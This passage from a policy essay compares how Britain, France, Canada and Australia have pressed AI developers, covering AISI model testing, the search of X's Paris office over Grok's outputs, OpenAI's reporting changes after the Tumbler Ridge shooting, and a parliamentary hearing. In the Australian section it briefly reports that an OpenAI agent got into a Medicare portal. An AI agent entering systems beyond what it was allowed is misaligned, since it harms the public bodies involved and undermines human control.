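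Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal, so the interruption may have been longer. On 12 October the government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in remarks quoted by the Indian Express (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He did not list the others, so it is unclear whether AISI has ever tested Mythos 5.1.

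Britain regained its access through diplomacy. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Nobody involved is reported to have mentioned or threatened the developers' London offices. Narayan cautioned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

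Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". A House of Commons committee took a similar view in November, listing the lack of a statutory power to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims and pause dangerous training. Giving these powers to a separate body might preserve AISI's good relations with the companies, as might having one handle whistleblowers' reports.

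Even with a statutory power, the British government would probably not have obtained Mythos 5.1 in September. It could have served an order on the British subsidiary, but the American parent held the model and would very likely have put Washington's apparent wishes first. The power would be more useful if a developer refused for commercial reasons and Washington did not object.

### Agreements in Japan, Canada and Australia

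Other governments have signed similar agreements. Japan's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to cooperate on AI evaluation methods, in the same week that the company opened its Tokyo office. The timing suggests that opening an office can at least provide the occasion for an agreement. Canada's federal government signed a memorandum with Cohere in August 2025, but Cohere has its headquarters in Toronto, so the memorandum is little evidence of how Canada deals with foreign developers.

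Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April with many of the same aims as Britain's, including economic benefits and keeping people safe (Australian Government, 2026). Australia had no significant frontier laboratory, and its AI safety institute was still being set up nearly two months later, when it agreed to share information and testing methods with AISI, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). A country can evidently get a developer to sign a non-binding agreement without having a research site or a working institute.

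### The search of X's Paris office

On 3 February 2026, French police and Europol officers searched the Paris office of the social network X. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit had been investigating X for a year, at first over claims that the company had manipulated its recommendation algorithm, which X had refused to hand over. The investigation later widened to Grok, X's built-in chatbot, after it produced posts denying the Holocaust and users made it generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Grok is developed by xAI, the AI company of X's owner, Elon Musk, so this is the closest of these cases to a police search of a frontier developer.

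French prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called X employees as witnesses the same week. Musk denounced the investigation as a political attack and reportedly did not attend. The US Justice Department reportedly refused to help the investigators.

The French authorities could reach the premises, equipment and staff of X's French subsidiary, but those staff did not build Grok, whose developers work mainly in California. A search might turn up messages about how the company handled complaints, but the people who could explain how xAI trained the model were outside France, and the model very likely was too. The French office would have been more useful to investigators if researchers had worked there.

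French authorities could detain Musk himself if he travelled to France. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when his plane landed near Paris, and a judge barred him from leaving the country for months. Telegram had no research site in France, but in a criminal investigation an executive's travel can matter more than where the company has its offices.

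### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A week after the Paris search, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June because of what she wrote about violence. Some employees had wanted to tell the police, but the company decided the account did not show a credible and imminent threat. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

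Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's senior safety staff to Ottawa. The summons had no legal force, since Canada had no law requiring the company to report such an account and a minister cannot compel American employees to attend a meeting. They still came on 24 February. Solomon said he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures, and ministers made clear that legislation was possible.

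Two days later OpenAI wrote to him that it had loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police and would have reported the account under the new ones. It promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts, as the attacker had done. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town in writing.

Canada got OpenAI to change its policy within about two weeks by asking in public. OpenAI had no known research site in the country, and the relevant staff worked in the US. But it had millions of Canadian users, and it faced a horrified public and the prospect of lawsuits and a new law. The concession was also small. Reporting more accounts to the police takes some staff time and loses OpenAI some of its users' trust, but it does not delay a model. Canada's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a minister could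 get a developer to change how it trains a model.

Whether this was compulsion is also debatable. Solomon made a request backed by the threat of a law, which puts the case somewhere between AISI's invitations and the search in Paris.

### The Australian hearing

In October 2026, an Australian parliamentary hearing examined how an OpenAI agent had got into a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion had become public the month before. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention AI agents hacking governments among the events that make Britain's early investment in AISI look shrewd.

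Australian parliamentary committees can order people to give evidence and produce documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, a person who refuses can face up to six months in prison, and a company a fine of up to A$25,000. In practice the power covers only the people a company has in Australia, which for OpenAI means its Sydney office, set up mainly to serve customers and deal with government, and not the engineers in San Francisco who built the agent. Committees usually invite witnesses before they consider ordering them to appear, and a company that wants government contracts has good reason to accept.

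Parliamentarians obtained testimony at the hearing even though the country has no major research site. This achieved less than AISI's tests, because a witness can tell parliamentarians what the company has concluded about an agent's behaviour, but parliamentarians cannot test the agent themselves. In this case, they were also asking after the agent had already entered a government system.

### Did the research sites matter?

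| Case | What the government wanted | Power used | What it got | Was a local research site needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, model testing | Access before release | None; voluntary cooperation | Tests of over 30 models, but not Mythos 5.1 before release | Unclear |
| UK, Anthropic's expansion | A larger London presence and a share listing | Persuasion | An office for up to 800, no listing so far | The existing office and nearby talent probably helped |
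| France, X | Evidence and interviews | Criminal search and summonses | Access to the office; Musk reportedly stayed away | No |
| Canada, OpenAI | Earlier warnings to police | Public demand and threat of a law | New reporting criteria and an apology | No |
| Australia, OpenAI | An account of the Medicare intrusion | Parliamentary inquiry | Testimony | No |

AISI's access to models is the most valuable thing any of these governments obtained, but Britain's research sites, which are by far the largest, do not seem to explain it. AISI tests models that American companies build largely in California, and which companies give it access does not depend on the size of their London offices. OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 200 staff in London in the spring, yet in early September OpenAI gave AISI its newest model and Anthropic did not. The testers' nationality fits the Mythos 5.1 decision much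 better than office size does, because American testers got the model and apparently nobody else did.

Expertise better explains why AISI had access. It has £360 million in government funding, according to The Star. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI gives developers skilled testing for free. Canada and Japan also have safety institutes and offices of American AI companies, but on Cavanaugh and Singer's account neither shared AISI's early access to Mythos. AISI also has some standing that does not depend on access, because institutes and independent testers in several countries, including the US, already use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations.

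Market size explains less of what governments have obtained. The EU has a much bigger market than Britain and far stronger law, yet ENISA waited months for access to a model that Britain's AISI had already tested. Market size probably matters more in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where a company wants to keep its users and avoid a new law.

AISI's expertise came partly from the research sites, which is a good argument for their importance. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, joined from DeepMind in London, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Government salaries are lower than the companies', so it helps that researchers can join AISI without moving and return to a developer later. Joint research with DeepMind is also easier when the two teams can meet in person. If the laboratories left London, AISI might keep its access for a year or two while gradually losing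 its supply of new recruits. A comparison of individual disputes would miss this slow effect.

Personal ties extend well beyond engineers. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, sought approval in 2025 for a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. Matt Clifford took a senior role at the company while chairing ARIA, a state agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked ministers what assessment of conflicts of interest they had made before letting Clifford keep the ARIA post, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing him from particular decisions. Such connections might get a minister's call answered quickly, but they might also make ministers slower to legislate. Neither man's role obviously depends on Anthropic having researchers in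 London.

The five cases show that a government can obtain testimony or a modest change in safety policy without hosting a research site, as in Canada and Australia, and that hosting one does not guarantee access to a model, as with Mythos 5.1. They cannot show how much a research site improves a government's chances, because they differ in country, company, power and demand, and include only requests that became public. If a developer quietly dropped a plan because an official in London objected, or refused a request, there may be no record of it.

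A stricter test would be a developer closing its London laboratory while AISI's budget and US policy stayed the same. If the company kept giving AISI its models for several years afterwards, the laboratory was probably not the reason it had shared them. No frontier developer has yet closed its London laboratory under those conditions.
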